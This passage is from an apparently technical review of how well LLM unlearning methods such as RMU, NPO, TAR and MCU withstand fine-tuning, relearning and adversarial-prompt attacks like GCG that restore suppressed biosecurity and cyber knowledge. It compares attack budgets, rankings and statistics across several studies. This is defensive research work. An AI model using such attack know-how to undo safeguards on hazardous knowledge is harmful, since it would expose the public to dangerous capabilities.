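Lost ability explains RMU's falling score on the novels, but not the flat scores on WMDP, because MMLU hardly changed there either. Larger weight changes could explain the flat scores. Fan and colleagues tried learning rates on WMDP up to five times the rate Zhang and colleagues used on MUSE, and their NPO model lost enough general ability to suggest that its weights had moved a long way. RMU concentrates its changes in three layers. If this explanation is right, NPO at a gentler setting would be vulnerable on WMDP too, and the apparent difference between benchmarks would come from how hard each group trained. Counting the weights that round to a new 4-bit level after unlearning on both benchmarks would test this.

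## How much fine-tuning is needed, and what hardened methods change

A fine-tuning attack can update the weights once or thousands of times, and tests of unlearning on WMDP-Bio have used attacks of very different lengths. The table groups these attacks by training data. Percentages in the last column are recovered shares unless otherwise noted in the row.

| Training data | Budget | What came back |
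|---|---|---|
| Forget domain | 5 abstracts (Łucki and colleagues) | RMU 94%, DPO 81%, NPO 51% |
| Forget domain | 400 passages in 100 steps (Fan and colleagues, Qwen2.5-14B) | accuracy of 0.79 for RMU and 0.69 for NPO |
| Forget domain | 628 facts, up to 6 passes (Deeb and Roger) | at least 88% of the original model's accuracy on other facts |
| Forget domain | about 345 sentences, 100 passes (*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*) | NPO 107%, RMU 62% |
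| Ordinary biology | 10 examples (Łucki and colleagues) | RMU 92%, DPO 80%, NPO 66% |
| Ordinary biology | 64 passages in 1 step (Che and colleagues) | over 25 points of accuracy for six of eight methods |
| Ordinary biology | 1,000 examples (Łucki and colleagues) | everything, for all three methods |
| Unrelated | 400 Wikitext passages in 50 steps (Che and colleagues) | little |
| Unrelated | 8,000 examples in 250 steps (Fan and colleagues, Qwen2.5-14B) | accuracy of 0.32 to 0.36 for RMU and 0.53 to 0.70 for NPO |
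| Unrelated | web text, 1,000 steps (Doshi and Stickland) | nearly everything, for RMU and LLMU |

The type of fine-tuning data matters more than the amount. Ten ordinary biology examples undid most of RMU's effect on Zephyr, while 8,000 examples of school mathematics or sentence classification left most of it in place on Qwen. General web text did undo RMU, usually within about 100 steps. Fan and colleagues trained on unrelated tasks for longer, 250 steps, so training length can't explain the difference. The biology in web pages or the use of different models might explain it.

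More fine-tuning on the same kind of data recovers more of the unlearned knowledge. A model unlearned with NPO regained 66% of what it had lost after training on ten ordinary biology examples, and all of it after 1,000. Across studies, though, the amount of fine-tuning is a poor predictor of recovery. RMU regained 92% in Łucki and colleagues' test but only 62% after a much longer attack in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*. The second study tested recovery on facts missing from the attack's training data, and its RMU model had also lost about 20 points on MMLU.

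Step counts aren't directly comparable either, because the number of passages per step varies. Fan and colleagues' relearning attack used 100 steps of four passages each, while Che and colleagues' attack used a single step of 64. The first attack therefore took 100 times as many steps but used only about six times as many passages.

### One step, sixteen steps or fifty

Che and colleagues' one-step result is the strongest evidence in their comparison that unlearning mostly suppresses knowledge, because one update on 64 passages from ordinary biology papers is too little to have taught the answers. The eight methods had lowered WMDP-Bio accuracy by between 38 and 46 points, so a gain of over 25 points restored more than half of the loss. TAR, which resisted most of the fine-tuning runs, was presumably one of the two exceptions.

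Che and colleagues also counted how many times each attack runs the model forwards and backwards. Fine-tuning took 1 to 16 passes in each direction, and pruning took 224 forward passes. Among the prompt searches, PAIR took 1,920 forward passes, AutoPrompt took 2,560 to 12,800 and GCG took at least 5,120. These counts exaggerate the difference in computation, because a fine-tuning pass can process 64 passages of up to 512 tokens at once. Che and colleagues caution that the number of passes does not translate consistently into computation.

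Che and colleagues (2025) describe their fine-tuning runs inconsistently. The main text states that every run stayed within 16 steps and 128 examples, and the abstract repeats the 16-step figure. But the appendix lists four runs on 400 examples, three with 50 steps and one with 25. The 25 also looks wrong, because two passes over 400 examples in batches of 16 take 50 steps. The other five runs fit the description. Each used 64 examples for one or two passes, so the model saw at most 128 examples, counting repeats, in at most 16 steps. The claim may have been written with only those five runs in mind.

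The one-step result does not depend on this, because its run is among the five. The accuracies under the best tampering attack are less certain, since they may come from the longer runs. It would be safer to say that fine-tuning on a few hundred passages for at most 50 steps undid most of the unlearning, and that for most methods a single step undid more than half.

### How far flattening the loss can protect

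*Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (Yan, Liu and Jiang, 2025) defines a "relearn margin" as the smallest change to the weights that brings the unwanted behaviour back. SAM, which flattens the forget loss around the unlearned weights, is meant to widen this margin. An attacker who trains for longer may still cross the wider margin.

A rough calculation suggests that the region SAM protects is small compared with an ordinary attack. Fan and colleagues tried radii of up to 0.1. In its first step Adam, a common training algorithm, moves each weight by about the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.00005 and eight billion weights, the total distance is

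0.00005 × √8,000,000,000 ≈ 4.5

An attack that changed only 1% of the weights would still move the weights by about 0.45. SAM protects against the most damaging direction within its radius. An attack moves in some other direction, so the protection may extend beyond that radius in practice, but the method doesn't guarantee it.

The tests are consistent with SAM delaying relearning. Fan and colleagues relearned for 100 steps on up to 400 passages and found that NPO+SAM resisted the attack better than NPO. The longer attack in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* raised NPO+SAM's accuracy on WMDP-Bio from 29.2% to 61.9%, compared with 66.7% for plain NPO after the attack and 64.0% for the original model. On cybersecurity, both versions returned to the original model's level. The group that ran this test was promoting a rival method and may have tuned SAM less carefully than its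 developers would, but poor tuning can explain little of a recovery to 61.9%.

Yan and colleagues report that NPO+SAM, like gradient ascent, is prone to catastrophic collapse. On the MUSE novels, its score for retained knowledge fell to near zero after enough unlearning steps, and the method collapsed again under relearning. Retained ability therefore needs measuring both before and after the attack.

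Their own method, PRISM, combines a flat forget loss with a second kind of smoothing. They train a small classifier to tell harmful activations from harmless ones, and include slightly altered activations in its training to make it harder to fool. They then train the language model until the classifier places forget-set text well inside the harmless region. They report that PRISM beat the other methods in their own tests on WMDP and MUSE.

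### TAR at short and long budgets

TAR trains a model against simulated fine-tuning, so it was tested against much longer attacks than any other method. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) reported 28 attacks and resistance to fine-tuning of up to 5,000 steps. The claim was later narrowed to 26 attacks and hundreds of steps.

Che and colleagues' longest fine-tuning run had 50 steps, so their comparison doesn't show whether any defence would hold at 500 or 5,000. They nevertheless conclude that their results, together with concurrent work by Qi and colleagues on the durability of safeguards for open models, show that defences designed to resist tampering "can be easily undone". Their results support this for RepNoise, which fine-tuning on a few hundred passages largely undid, and for the refusal-trained version of TAR, which also failed under tampering. The results don't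 support it for the unlearned TAR model, which resisted most of their runs and failed mainly by losing fluency.

Because Che and colleagues trained their TAR model against 16-step attacks, there is less reason to expect it to resist attacks with a different length, learning rate or dataset. The developers' larger set of test attacks covers some of this variation, but testers outside the group may choose settings the developers did not think of.

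### Unlearning in directions that are harder to restore

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* explains why relearning works so quickly. The explanation relies on principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a model's activations vary most from one text to another. On forget-set text, a few dominant components account for nearly all of the variation, followed by a long tail of minor ones. The method's developers compared the activations before unlearning (h₀), after it (h₁) and after relearning (h₂), and calculated for each component v

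recovery ratio = [(h₁ − h₂) · v] / [(h₁ − h₀) · v]

A ratio of 1 means that relearning completely reversed the change in that direction. Unlearning mostly changed the dominant components, where the ratio was often above 0.9. The ratio was much lower in the minor components. The same pattern appeared with several unlearning methods and forget-set sizes, and when unlearning trained only a small set of added weights.

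Their mathematical analysis treats the model as responding linearly to small weight changes. It predicts that after T steps of relearning, the recovery ratio of a component with variance σ² is about

1 − exp(−c · σ² · T)

where c is a constant. Suppose that c · σ² is 0.5 for a dominant component. Six steps then recover 95% of the change. For a component with a hundredth of the variance, six steps recover 3%, and reaching 95% takes 600 steps. By this formula, moving the unlearning into minor components delays the attacker without stopping it.

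The developers argue that more training may not help, because minor components mostly encode what is particular to each text. The updates from different texts therefore point in different directions and cancel out. If ρ is the share of a component's variance that related texts have in common, the ratio of useful signal to noise in a batch of B texts is about

√(B · ρ / (1 − ρ))

For ρ = 0.01 and a batch of eight, this is 0.28, so noise dominates. With 1,000 related texts, it rises to 3.2. Unless ρ is exactly zero, an attacker can compensate with more data, so this protection also depends on the attacker's budget.

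Minor component unlearning (MCU) removes the average activation and the dominant components before calculating the forget loss. It can be added to a representation-based method such as RMU or to MLP Breaking. MLP Breaking targets the layers' feed-forward blocks, where models are thought to store many facts, and trains their outputs to point away from the original outputs. Both also work with CIR (collapse of irrelevant representations), which Sondej and Yang proposed in 2025. CIR filters each weight update to remove the directions that many texts share.

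The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B in percent. The attack trained on 80% of the facts and the test used the other 20%, following Deeb and Roger's design. The MMLU scores are for the models that unlearned biology.

| | MMLU | Biology: unlearned | Biology: after attack | Cyber: unlearned | Cyber: after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.1 | 64.0 | n/a | 57.6 | n/a |
| RMU | 45.5 | 26.7 | 49.8 | 28.7 | 54.6 |
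| RMU + MCU | 46.5 | 28.0 | 48.7 | 28.8 | 53.9 |
| MLP Breaking | 58.7 | 29.9 | 58.8 | 27.3 | 55.8 |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 60.3 | 29.1 | 57.5 | 26.0 | 52.0 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 64.8 | 22.1 | 29.7 | 20.2 | 37.2 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + SAM | 64.9 | 25.9 | 31.4 | 26.2 | 28.5 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 64.5 | 22.8 | 26.4 | 25.9 | 31.6 |

Most of the protection comes from CIR. Adding it to MLP Breaking lowered biology accuracy after the attack by 29 points, while MCU alone lowered it by about one. Adding MCU to CIR lowered accuracy by another three points in biology and six in cybersecurity. Unlike TAR, the combination kept nearly all of the model's MMLU score, so general damage probably doesn't explain its resistance. However, the developers did not test the model's writing or its answers to safe questions close to the forbidden subject.

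They conclude that SAM gives only limited and inconsistent improvements, and leave its results out of their main table. The full results in the appendix are more favorable to SAM. They include six comparisons of SAM and MCU on top of CIR, covering biology, cybersecurity and dates of historical events. The SAM version scored lower after the attack in two of the six, and in one of those two it also had a lower MMLU score. The appendix also appears to contain a copying error, since MLP Breaking with SAM has the same five numbers for cybersecurity as for dates.

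The test sets are small. The filtered biology set has 144 questions, so the held-out fifth has about 29. If each answer were scored as right or wrong, an accuracy near 25% on 29 questions would have a standard error of about eight points. The developers instead average the probability that the model gives to the right option, which is less noisy. Still, the three-point gap between CIR with and without MCU is too small to be strong evidence on its own. The 20-point gap between RMU and the combinations with CIR is much less likely to be due to chance.

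Among versions that had forgotten equally well, the one with MCU still recovered less after the attack, by four points in biology and six in cybersecurity. On Gemma2-9B and Qwen3-8B, adding MCU to CIR lowered accuracy after the attack on all three subjects. But a small change to the method, leaving the average activation in place, raised biology accuracy after the attack to 35.4%, which is worse than with CIR alone.

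They also tried an attack designed for their method, which trains the unlearned model to reproduce the original model's activations. It raised the biology score of the MCU combination from 23.9% to 28.0%, and that of a gradient-ascent model from 35.1% to 64.7%. An attacker who had the original model would have no reason to attack the unlearned one, so this is more a test of what the weights retain than a realistic threat. The developers did not test adversarial prompts or quantization.

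### Who ran the attack, and with which settings

Hardened methods tend to do better in their developers' tests than in other people's.

| | Test by the method's developers | Test by another group |
|---|---|---|
| RepNoise | 10,000 harmful questions with answers: harmfulness of 0.12 or 0.13, against 0.72 to 0.74 undefended | up to 400 biology passages: 88% of the lost accuracy returned |
| TAR | up to 5,000 steps: resisted | up to 50 steps: mostly resisted, but the model could barely write |
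| NPO+SAM | up to 400 passages in 100 steps: better than NPO | 100 passes over about 345 sentences: 61.9%, against 64.0% for the original |

This does not show that the developers' results were wrong, because the second test usually used different data, a different model or a different score. RepNoise's developers also shared an author with the group that ran the second test.

MCU's results come from its own developers. CIR's are somewhat more credible because they come from a different group, which wanted to beat CIR and so had no reason to overstate its performance. But that group built its best method on top of CIR and took the filtered questions and the accuracy measure from CIR's developers, so the replication is only partly independent.

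The usual way of testing also favours the defence in several ways. It measures accuracy after a fixed amount of fine-tuning, when accuracy may still be rising. In the example above, a method that put its changes into minor components would look nearly untouched after six steps and largely undone after 600. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* handles this better than most, since its attack runs for 100 passes in biology and cybersecurity and it reports the highest accuracy on the smoothed curve. However, the attack is narrow because it keeps repeating the same few hundred sentences.

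An untuned learning rate has a similar effect. If it is too low, the weights barely move within the attack's budget, and if it is too high, the attack damages the model before the knowledge returns. Either result looks like resistance. The best rate probably differs between methods, yet comparisons usually run the same few settings against all of them, while developers tune their own methods. MCU's developers chose how many directions to remove partly based on accuracy after the attack, and describe no similar search over the attacker's learning rate. In biology, three other values they tried would have given slightly better results, so this probably did not inflate MCU's results much. Deeb and Roger did tune the attack, choosing the best of six learning rates for every model.

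Random seeds, which determine things like the order of the training examples, matter because an attacker can repeat the attack and keep the best result, whereas a defence has to withstand every attempt. TAR gave up more than ten points in one of nine runs. If each new attempt had the same chance and the attempts were independent, 20 of them would succeed at least once with probability

1 − (8/9)²⁰ ≈ 0.91

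Attempts with similar settings would not be fully independent, so the true figure is probably lower, but judging a defence by one average run can still make it look much safer than it is. Repeated attempts are also practical, since by Che and colleagues' count, 160 fine-tuning runs of 16 steps take about as many passes as their shortest GCG search.

A search can also make an attack look stronger than it is if researchers pick the best run by its score on the test questions, since some of that score will be luck. Choosing the settings on separate questions would avoid this, but that is difficult with only 144 questions.

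### Comparing with a model that never learned the subject

A developer who is training a new model can filter hazardous texts out of the training data instead of unlearning them later. An attacker then has no hazardous knowledge to restore and has to teach it to the model. One fine-tuning step on 64 ordinary biology passages should do almost nothing to such a model. Deeb and Roger's attack should also leave its accuracy on held-out facts near chance however long it runs, much as it did for the model that had never seen their invented birthdays.

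Filtering cannot help with a model that is already trained, and a filtered model may still work out dangerous knowledge from harmless facts, as Barez and colleagues warn. But filtered models would supply the baseline that WMDP lacks. Researchers could unlearn the subject in an otherwise identical unfiltered model, fine-tune it and the filtered model on the same biology texts, and count the examples each needs to reach, say, 50% on WMDP-Bio. If the unlearned model needed far fewer, the difference would show how much the knowledge left in its weights helped the attacker.

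## How far the studies agree on which methods hold up

Four of the studies attacked overlapping sets of methods and scored them on the same biology questions, so we can compare their rankings. The table covers the nine methods that at least two of these studies tested. Each number is a method's rank by WMDP-Bio accuracy after the attack, where 1 is the lowest accuracy.

The rankings under prompt attacks use the best of five attacks in Che and colleagues, the best of three in Diamant and colleagues, and enhanced GCG alone in Łucki and colleagues. The rankings under changes to the model use the best tampering attack in Che and colleagues and fine-tuning on five forget-set examples in Łucki and colleagues. Fan and colleagues mostly compare whole families of methods in their written findings, so their columns use words instead of rankings. In those columns, "strong" and "weak" describe how methods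 without hardening compare with each other.

| Method | Prompts: Che and colleagues (of 8) | Prompts: Diamant and colleagues (of 5, Llama / Zephyr) | Prompts: Łucki and colleagues (of 3) | Prompts: Fan and colleagues | Tampering: Che and colleagues (of 8) | Fine-tuning: Łucki and colleagues (of 3) | Relearning: Fan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 6 | 1 / 1 | 3 | weak | 2 | 3 | weak |
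| RR | 2 | n/a | n/a | weak | 6 | n/a | weak |
| RMU+LAT | 8 | n/a | n/a | no clear gain over RMU | 3 (tied) | n/a | no consistent gain over RMU |
| TAR | 3 | n/a | n/a | better than RMU | 1 | n/a | better than RMU |
| GradDiff | 1 | n/a | n/a | strong | 7 | n/a | strong |
| NPO | n/a | 3 / 4 | 1 | strong | n/a | 1 | strong |
| SimNPO | n/a | 4 / 2 | n/a | strong | n/a | n/a | strong |
| ELM | 7 | 2 / 5 | n/a | almost no resistance | 8 | n/a | weak |
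| DPO | n/a | n/a | 2 | varies within its family | n/a | 2 | weak |

RMU is the only method that appears in all four studies, and its rank under prompt attacks ranges from first to last. TAR is the only one that does well in every column where it appears, but the model it produced could barely write. Rankings also don't show how large the differences are. In Che and colleagues' tampering results, third and seventh place are only three points of accuracy apart.

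### The family that recovers most changes with the attack

The studies differ on which family of methods holds up worst under fine-tuning on biology text. In Che and colleagues' results it is the refusal-based family, represented only by ELM, which regained 47 points of accuracy. In Łucki and colleagues' results it is the representation-based family, with RMU regaining 32.5 points, compared with 29.4 for DPO and 17.9 for NPO. Fan and colleagues rank both of those families behind the divergence-based one.

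The methods rank differently after fine-tuning on unrelated data. On Qwen2.5-14B, averaged over the three unrelated datasets, NPO, the divergence-based method, regained the most accuracy (25 points), while RMU regained about two points. Relearning on the same models restored more accuracy to RMU (47 points) than to NPO (33 points).

Under prompt attacks, each of the three families does worst in at least one test. ELM regained the most in Che and colleagues' tests, and Fan and colleagues found that it had almost no resistance. RMU regained the most in Łucki and colleagues' tests. In Diamant and colleagues' tests, ELM regained the most on Zephyr, while SimNPO and OrthoGrad regained the most on Llama, at 34 and 35 points. Direction ablation and pruning affected RMU most, but only Łucki and colleagues tried direction ablation among these four studies, and they pruned only three methods.

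A method's family is also a weak guide to how well it holds up, because methods in the same family can behave so differently. Under Che and colleagues' tampering attacks, RMU and RR, which share a family, ended nine points apart, while RR and GradDiff, from different families, ended one point apart. The study also includes only one divergence-based method, GradDiff, and one refusal-based method, ELM, so its results for each of those families cover a single method in a single configuration.

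### The same five methods on two base models

Diamant and colleagues tested five methods on both Llama-3-8B and Zephyr-7B with the same attacks, so the methods' rankings can be compared across the two models. From lowest to highest worst-case biology accuracy, the order is RMU, ELM, NPO, SimNPO and OrthoGrad on Llama, and RMU, SimNPO, OrthoGrad, NPO and ELM on Zephyr.

Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree. It takes every pair of items and counts the pairs that both rankings put in the same order (C) and the pairs that they put in opposite orders (D):

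τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Identical rankings give 1, exactly reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give 0 on average. For each of the ten pairs of the five methods, the table shows which method had the lower accuracy after attack and by how many points.

| Pair | Llama | Zephyr | Same order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU and each of the other four | RMU, by 21 or more | RMU, by 5 or more | yes (4 pairs) |
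| SimNPO and OrthoGrad | SimNPO, by 2.4 | SimNPO, by 6.0 | yes |
| ELM and NPO | ELM, by 5.1 | NPO, by 2.4 | no |
| ELM and SimNPO | ELM, by 11.0 | SimNPO, by 12.7 | no |
| ELM and OrthoGrad | ELM, by 13.4 | OrthoGrad, by 6.7 | no |
| NPO and SimNPO | NPO, by 5.9 | SimNPO, by 10.3 | no |
| NPO and OrthoGrad | NPO, by 8.3 | OrthoGrad, by 4.3 | no |

The two rankings agree on the order of five pairs of methods and disagree on five, so Kendall's τ = (5 − 5) / 10 = 0. Only RMU has the same rank in both, and it is in four of the five pairs that agree. Without RMU, one pair agrees and five disagree, so τ falls to −0.67.

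Random variation from the choice of test questions doesn't explain the disagreement between the Llama and Zephyr rankings. The difference between two accuracies near 50% on 1,273 questions has a standard error of about two points, so ELM's small deficit against NPO on Zephyr might be luck. The gaps in the other four reversals are larger than that on both models. In those four, ELM and NPO beat SimNPO and OrthoGrad on Llama and lose to both on Zephyr. If ELM had also beaten NPO on Zephyr and the other pairs had stayed the same, tau would be 0.2.

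Five methods are too few to say much about rankings in general, though. Only five of the 120 possible orders of five items agree with a given order closely enough for a tau of 0.8 or more. Unrelated rankings could easily produce a lower tau, and rankings that would agree moderately over a longer list could produce a tau of 0. The result does show that these particular positions are unstable, so it is risky to choose NPO over SimNPO for one model because of its rank on the other.

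The Zephyr and Llama tests also differ in more than the base model. For RMU, NPO and SimNPO, Diamant and colleagues attacked released weights on Zephyr but trained their own versions on Llama. They used released ELM weights on both base models and trained OrthoGrad themselves on both, though with a learning rate twice as high on Llama. The order of this more comparable pair still reversed, so differences in who trained the model can't fully explain the changes in ranking. How much each model had unlearned also matters. SimNPO ranks second on Zephyr, but its model still scored 45.6% before any attack.

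The cybersecurity results look more consistent. Eight pairs of methods rank in the same order on both models and two rank in the opposite order, for a Kendall's tau of 0.6. But on Zephyr the five worst-case accuracies all lie between 31.8% and 36.8%, and SimNPO, OrthoGrad and ELM are within 1.5 percentage points of one another, so some of the agreement could be due to chance.

The ranking of methods changes less when the base model stays the same and only the subject changes, from biology to cybersecurity, with a tau of 0.6 on Llama and 0.8 on Zephyr. This is partly because seven of the ten models appear to have been tested on both subjects, judging by their identical MMLU scores in the two sets of results.

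Fan and colleagues also changed the base model, but only for NPO and RMU. Under fine-tuning, the two methods differed on Qwen2.5-14B as they had on Llama, but their written answers differed less. NPO's entailment score was 0.02 and RMU's 0.16 on Llama, compared with 0.28 and 0.34 on Qwen. RMU's resistance to unrelated fine-tuning did not hold on Zephyr, where Wang, Zhang and colleagues, from the same group, found that it wore off faster than NPO's.

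### GradDiff against RMU under fine-tuning

Fan and colleagues report that GradDiff, like the other divergence-based methods, resists relearning better than RMU. In Che and colleagues' results, the best tampering attack brought GradDiff to 0.67 and RMU to 0.57. That ten-point difference is about five standard errors, so the two studies do disagree.

The choice of measure can't be the cause in Che and colleagues' results. GradDiff started at 0.25 and RMU at 0.26, so GradDiff did worse both in the level it reached and in the gap from its starting point (42 points against 31). All eight methods rank in the same order by level and by gap, except that the gap breaks one tie.

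Damage to the model is a better candidate for explaining the conflict, but it would have to protect GradDiff in one study and not in the other. If a broken model is hard to repair, more damaged models should recover less. Using the MT-Bench ratings, this holds for 17 of the 25 untied pairs of methods in Che and colleagues' results, and for 15 of 18 when GradDiff is left out. GradDiff is the main exception, since it was almost as damaged as TAR but recovered nearly fully. Fan and colleagues' GradDiff was also badly damaged, with an entailment score of 0.03.

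The two studies could disagree because their attacks differed in strength. Fan and colleagues used one relearning recipe for every method. Che and colleagues tried fine-tuning runs that varied the data, the learning rate and the number of weights updated, then reported the most successful tampering result for each method. The runs that recovered the most from GradDiff and from RMU may therefore have been different. Taking the worst result across different attacks measures how badly each method can fail, while a single fixed attack compares the methods under equal conditions, so the studies can disagree without either being wrong.

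One run allows a closer comparison with Fan and colleagues because it also used 400 forget-set passages and a learning rate of 0.00002, although it went through the passages twice and in larger batches. If GradDiff also recovered more than RMU in that run, the difference would probably come from the unlearned models rather than the attack.

Those models differed, although Fan and colleagues used Che and colleagues' settings for both methods unless they specified their own. Che and colleagues trained GradDiff with LoRA on batches of 32, at a learning rate of 0.0001 and with a weight of 14 on the forget loss. Fan and colleagues used batches of four and searched learning rates only up to 0.00005. Either difference could change how deeply the models unlearned, and nobody has trained GradDiff both ways and attacked the resulting models.

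Results from outside these two studies suggest that the length of the attack may explain the difference. NPO's lead over RMU in Łucki and colleagues' tests disappeared once the attack used 1,000 examples. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* used a much longer attack and found that NPO did worse than RMU, as GradDiff did in Che and colleagues' tests. Divergence-based methods may mainly slow an attacker down, which would favour them under short attacks with fixed settings but not under longer or better-tuned ones. The evidence is indirect, since the RMU model that faced the longer attack was itself damaged.

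### RMU under adversarial prompts

The other conflict is harder to explain by a difference in attacks, because all three studies used enhanced GCG. Fan and colleagues found representation-based methods more vulnerable than divergence-based ones on Llama, and Łucki and colleagues found RMU more vulnerable than NPO on Zephyr. Diamant and colleagues found the opposite on both models.

On Zephyr, both groups attacked the same released RMU model, so their results probably differ because they ran the attack differently. Replacing the 36.4% with Łucki and colleagues' 53.9% would drop RMU from first to fourth of the five methods, almost level with ELM at 54.1%. This is somewhat unfair to RMU, since a better search might have raised the other methods' scores too.

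Diamant and colleagues' search recovered 65% of what NPO had suppressed on Zephyr, compared with 47% in Łucki and colleagues' test of their own NPO model, so it was not weak in general. It seems to have done badly against RMU in particular, which is surprising because it tried to match the original model's activations at layers 5 to 7, the same layers that RMU edits in Che and colleagues' version. The search is sensitive to its starting point, and a run that gets stuck gives the same low recovery as a resistant model. Repeating it from several starting points and keeping the best result for each method would show how much of RMU's lead on Zephyr is real.

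On Llama, no one else has attacked Diamant and colleagues' RMU model, and its training probably matters more. It lost far more general ability than Che and colleagues' version. Diamant and colleagues report an "intervention strength" α of 5. If this is the weight on RMU's retain loss, which α usually denotes, it is one eighteenth of the 90 that Che and colleagues used. A weaker retain loss would let RMU's distortion spread to harmless text, which fits the model's collapse on safe biology questions. An adversarial prefix can restore the hazardous answers only if it stops the subject from triggering the distortion, and that is harder when nearly all of biology triggers it.

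General damage alone would not have this effect, as SimNPO's recovery on Llama showed. The tau between the five methods' MMLU losses and their worst-case accuracy is 0 on Llama and −0.2 on Zephyr. A positive value would mean that the more damaged models recovered less. In these results, a method's MMLU loss doesn't predict how well it resists prompts, though a test based on written answers could give a different result.

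On Llama, RMU had both the smallest gap and the lowest accuracy, so it ranks first by either measure. On Zephyr, SimNPO ranks first by gap because all three attacks lowered its accuracy. Ranking by gap therefore favors the method that had unlearned least, a weakness shared by Fan and colleagues' overall ranking. Tau between the two models' rankings by gap is −0.2.

In biology, taking the maximum over unlike attacks matters for only one of the five methods, ELM on Zephyr, where Crescendo scored about five points higher than GCG. With GCG alone, ELM would move ahead of NPO, and tau between the two models would rise from 0 to 0.2. RMU's highest score came from GCG on both models, so taking the maximum does not explain its position.

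Che and colleagues' results fit neither side completely. RMU was more vulnerable to their prompt attacks than GradDiff was, as Fan and colleagues would predict, but RR was nearly as resistant as GradDiff, although Fan and colleagues count it among the vulnerable methods. RR's resistance probably reflects the attacks used. Che and colleagues used ordinary GCG, which had failed against RMU until Łucki and colleagues redesigned it. RR disrupts activations in a similar way to RMU, so it could look safe for the same reason.

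ELM's results are much more consistent across studies than RMU's. The best prompt attack raised ELM's accuracy by 14 points in Che and colleagues' tests and by 16 points in Diamant and colleagues' tests on Llama, even though the attacks and the ELM models came from different groups. RMU's accuracy rose by 8 and 3 points in the same tests, and on Zephyr its gains range from 5 to 24 points depending on who ran the attack.

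### How separate the studies are

Agreement between these studies is weaker evidence than agreement between four unrelated groups would be, because Fan and colleagues reused Che and colleagues' settings on the same base model. Their shared finding that latent adversarial training adds nothing to RMU may reflect one group's choice of settings, and so may their agreement about TAR.

Łucki and colleagues and Diamant and colleagues attacked the same RMU model. The NPO and SimNPO models that Diamant and colleagues used on Zephyr came from the account of Fan and colleagues' group, which also developed SimNPO. Three of the four studies used an enhanced GCG attack based on the same design, so a blind spot in that design would affect all three.

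The shared RMU model shows how much the measurement itself varies. Before any attack, it scored 29.9% in Łucki and colleagues' test and 31.7% in Diamant and colleagues', while the unmodified Zephyr scored 64.4% and 65.9%. Differences of about two points between studies can therefore come from the scoring set-up. On MMLU, the unmodified Llama scored 0.64 in Che and colleagues' test and 0.60 in Diamant and colleagues'. That difference is nearly as large as the loss that Che and colleagues attribute to RMU.

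All four studies also rely mainly on the same multiple-choice questions. If those questions are unusually easy to answer from leftover cues, every study would overstate recovery in the same way, and comparing the studies would not expose the error.

### Which findings recur

In all four studies, methods that look equal before an attack perform differently under it. Łucki and colleagues' three models started within two points of one another, but were spread over 15 points after an attack using five forget-set examples. In Che and colleagues' tests, ELM had the lowest accuracy of the eight methods before the attacks and the highest afterwards. The same pattern appears with RMU and SimNPO on Llama, and with NPO and RMU in Fan and colleagues' comparison. This finding doesn't depend on how the methods rank, so the disputes over RMU and GradDiff don't affect it.

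All three studies that fine-tuned their models on biology text recovered most of the knowledge that RMU had suppressed. Diamant and colleagues did no fine-tuning, so their favourable results for RMU don't contradict this.

The finding that NPO resists forget-domain fine-tuning better than RMU has narrower support. It holds on Llama and Qwen in Fan and colleagues' tests and on Zephyr in Łucki and colleagues' tests, all of which used short attacks. The finding that NPO damages general ability more than RMU is about as well supported. NPO scored below RMU on MMLU in both of those studies and in Diamant and colleagues' tests on Zephyr, but in Diamant and colleagues' Llama comparison, the RMU model was heavily damaged instead.

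ELM did worse than RMU against prompt attacks in all three studies that tested both. On Zephyr, though, this ranking depends on the disputed RMU score, and the two methods would tie under the stronger attack.

Other claims rest on one comparison. Only Che and colleagues tested RepNoise and PB&J alongside other methods under many attacks, and only Diamant and colleagues tested OrthoGrad. Only Diamant and colleagues found that RMU resists adversarial prompts best. Pan and Wang found that RMU held up in ordinary conversation, but their users were not searching for a prompt that would break it. Fan and colleagues found that RMU withstands unrelated fine-tuning better than NPO, but Doshi and Stickland undid RMU on both of their models by training on web text.

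Most of the evidence that hardening helps comes from Fan and colleagues, but their entailment scores make it harder to interpret. The three hardened methods that improved resistance, NPO+SAM, NPO+IRM and TAR, all scored 0.00 on written answers, far below guessing. RMU+LAT, the one hardened method that brought no consistent gain, scored 0.21, slightly above plain RMU's 0.16. This pattern may be a coincidence, since there were only four hardened methods, but the comparison can't show whether hardening itself improved resistance or the models had stopped giving usable answers.
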